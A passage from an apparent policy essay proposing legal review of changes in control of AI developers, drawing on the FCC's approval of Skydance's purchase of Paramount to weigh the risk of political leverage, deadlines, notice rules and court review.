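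The third ground would apply to a founder who goes from 26 to 56 percent. The other shareholders could no longer vote her out, which was Judge Wald's worry about Metromedia. She could still get approval and keep her majority if, for example, the heads of security and safety kept a right to refuse that she could not take away on her own.

The statute should also list forbidden considerations: the political views that models express, prices, hiring, lawsuits, and whether another buyer would be better. The law already bars the FCC from considering that last question.

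The applicant could appeal, as could directors who had lost their seats, shareholders above a small threshold, the developer's senior safety staff and the attorney general of its home state. These people are likely to know what has changed. Employees would need protection from retaliation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a heading for whistleblower protections at frontier developers, and Congress could extend these to reports about control.

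### Skydance, Paramount and the price of approval

The main objection to this design is that a company may give officials almost anything to get a deal approved. The FCC's review of Skydance's purchase of Paramount is the clearest recent example.

Paramount owned the CBS network and a group of television stations. Skydance, a media company run by David Ellison, agreed to take it over in a deal the FCC valued at $8 billion. The FCC accepted the applications for review in September 2024. A conservative law group, the Center for American Rights, asked the FCC to make approval depend on commitments about ideological bias at CBS. In January 2025 the companies replied that conditions about viewpoints would replace CBS's editorial judgement and amount to an attack on the First Amendment.

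In a letter to the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, on 22 July 2025, Skydance promised that the new company's programming would embody a diversity of viewpoints "across the political and ideological spectrum" and that CBS's reporting would be fair and unbiased. It also promised that an ombudsman would evaluate complaints of bias for at least two years. It said it would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and confirmed that Paramount had ended its own. Two days later the FCC approved the deal by two votes to one, as Fortune (2025) reported.

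In *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the FCC refused a request from labour unions to require minimum levels of programmes made by their members. It did so partly because the First Amendment and section 326 of the Communications Act, which bars it from censoring broadcasts, prevented it from setting such a condition. A few pages later, it welcomed Skydance's promises about viewpoints. A footnote describes the approval as "not conditional", but in the conclusion the FCC made its finding "subject to the commitments". The FCC got promises about programming that it probably could not have ordered, and because they were voluntary, it did not have to defend them as conditions.

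In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) wrote that the FCC had used its power "to pressure Paramount to broker a private legal settlement" and was imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". The settlement ended President Trump's lawsuit against Paramount and CBS News, a suit she called baseless.

The evidence is stronger for her second charge than for her first. Skydance's promises are on the public record. It made them two days before approval, after arguing in January that the government could not lawfully require anything similar, and it is hard to explain the reversal except as a way to get the deal approved. The FCC called the lawsuit unrelated to its review, and nothing in the order shows that anyone at the agency asked for a settlement. But Paramount could see without an explicit demand that settling with the president might help.

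Carr, who supported the decision, said in a press release (FCC, 2025) that Americans no longer trusted the national news media to report fairly and that it was "time for a change". Commissioner Olivia Trusty, another supporter, called the deal the "free market at work", according to TheWrap's *Read FCC Commissioner Anna M. Gomez’s Scathing Dissent After Skydance-Paramount Approval*.

The advocacy group Public Knowledge called the ombudsman commitment unprecedented in *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*. The FCC disagreed, citing its 2011 approval of Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal, where it said a similar mechanism had prevented editorial bias. If that comparison is fair, it strengthens the objection, because the FCC would then have used approvals to influence news organisations under presidents of both parties.

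### What a president could ask an AI developer for

A president could use a review of an AI developer in the same way, and would have more to gain. An ombudsman at CBS has to deal with journalists who can argue with him in public or resign. A developer that promised its models would be "unbiased" about politics could keep the promise by changing how it trains them. The change would affect every conversation about an election or a war, and users might never learn of it.

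The president could also ask for access to a developer's models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups have already objected that the voluntary framework for vetting models is secret and gives the government priority access through a confidential process. A developer that urgently needed a new owner might agree to more, such as letting the military or the police use its strongest models without the usual limits.

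A president could also use the rule to influence who controls AI developers, by clearing a friend's purchase in a week and keeping a critic waiting for months. Nobody would have to issue a refusal that a court could review.

The rule is meant to stop a few people from gaining unchecked command of very capable models. If one politician can influence who controls each developer, the rule makes that danger worse, and the officials who are supposed to restrain a developer have a reason to protect it.

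Presidents already have other ways to put pressure on these companies. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) observed that technology companies need Trump's goodwill to keep winning large government contracts. He has also created a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton. A review would extend this pressure to internal events, such as an election of directors, in which the White House now has no formal say.

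### How far limits on the reviewer would help

Limiting the grounds for refusal helps less than it seems to. The FCC had no power to impose a condition on CBS's viewpoints, but Skydance offered one anyway. Because companies want fast and certain approval, they may offer concessions that the agency cannot legally demand. Officials can also find reasons to keep asking questions, since almost any filing leaves something out.

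The deadline matters more. Paramount and Skydance waited more than ten months, and each week without a decision gave them a reason to offer concessions. If a change takes effect automatically on day 90 unless the government has sued, a developer has little reason to make promises on day 60. The threat of a lawsuit would still put some pressure on developers, especially a company that could not raise money with a case pending, but the government would have to state its objection in public and prove it.

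An independent reviewer is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Congress designed the FCC as a commission whose members serve fixed terms and come from more than one party, yet Gomez called it "this once-independent FCC". Independence still helped in one way. Gomez had pressed for all the commissioners to vote on the deal, which led to a published order and a dissent that anyone can read, so she could expose the bargain even though she had no power to stop it.

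Giving the power to state officials would keep it away from the president. The OpenAI case suggests that they can use it well, but also that they bargain. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of its business. After the two attorneys general pressed it, the company kept the nonprofit in charge and accepted that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. These terms relate directly to the charity's mission. But OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, and must notify the state before moving it. That protects California's economy, but it is hard to see how it helps "all of humanity", the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

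Under a notice-only rule, officials could not withhold consent, so they would have much less to bargain with. A three-week warning that a lender was about to gain a veto over a developer's computing plan would still give directors, employees and journalists time to ask why. The notices would have to be public, apart from security details, because officials who alone knew about a coming change could use that information privately.

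Notice is often weak because nobody can act on it. Anthropic's founders got their special share lawfully and disclosed it in a published prospectus, so a further notice would have told outsiders little and given them no new way to object. A warning about a dangerous new controller only helps if someone has the legal power to stop the change. Notice works best for changes inside a company, because the directors can reverse those as soon as they find out.

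Court review did not restrain the Paramount decision. The FCC found that no objector had properly shown it was entitled to petition against the deal. The Center for American Rights, for example, had forgotten to serve its petition on the companies. The companies had won approval, so they had no reason to appeal. Skydance's promises were the part of the decision that most needed court review, but a court would have had great difficulty hearing a challenge to them.

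The statute could close this gap by making promises to the reviewer enforceable only if the parties publish them and a judge finds that they address one of the three grounds for refusal. Federal judges already review the Justice Department's antitrust settlements, though they seldom reject one. This would catch a written promise like Skydance's, but not a private understanding that the company will drop a lawsuit, hire a certain person or change how its model discusses the president.

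Even with all these limits, the approval tier would give the government some leverage it does not have now. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely a dangerous change of control is and whether people expect a future government to respect the limits. The notice tier carries much less risk, and Congress or a state could adopt it first.

### Investors and the people already in charge

Investors would worry more about delay and surprise than about refusals, which would be rare. A buyer who might have to wait 90 days will offer less for a developer that needs cash next month. A rule that names what triggers a review reduces this uncertainty, because a fund that buys 10 percent without veto rights would know it did not need to file.

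Some arrangements transfer control years after investors accept them, as Anthropic's trust did. A developer should be able to get approval when it signs the terms, so that investors know the outcome before they commit money. That approval would have to bind the government unless the filing was false. Nexstar, for example, complained when the FCC approved an agreement involving WPIX and later objected to the result.

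Objectors can add to the delay. Opponents of the Paramount deal included Project Rise Partners, which wanted to buy Paramount, and a toy company that complained about Paramount's trademark on the word "slime". The FCC treated all the opponents as informal objectors and answered their arguments. When Ellison increased his own share of the family's votes, the FCC opened a second round of objections. AI developers compete fiercely and could use the same procedure against one another. The reviewer should therefore ignore any objection that does not concern one of the grounds for refusal, and an amendment should restart the review clock only if it puts a different person in control.

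The rule could also protect whoever runs a developer now. Shareholders who wanted to replace a reckless board would have to go through a review that they could avoid by keeping it. Letting the new directors take their seats during the review would remove most of this advantage, but incumbents could still tell shareholders that the government might reject the newcomers, as Storer's management might have done if the FCC had required the long form.

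The people who control each developer when the rule takes effect would keep their positions without review. Congress could require every covered developer to file, within six months, a description of who controls it, including who can train, release and use its strongest models. Without that record, a chief executive who later bought a majority stake could say she had always been in control, and the reviewer would have only her word and her company's minutes as evidence.
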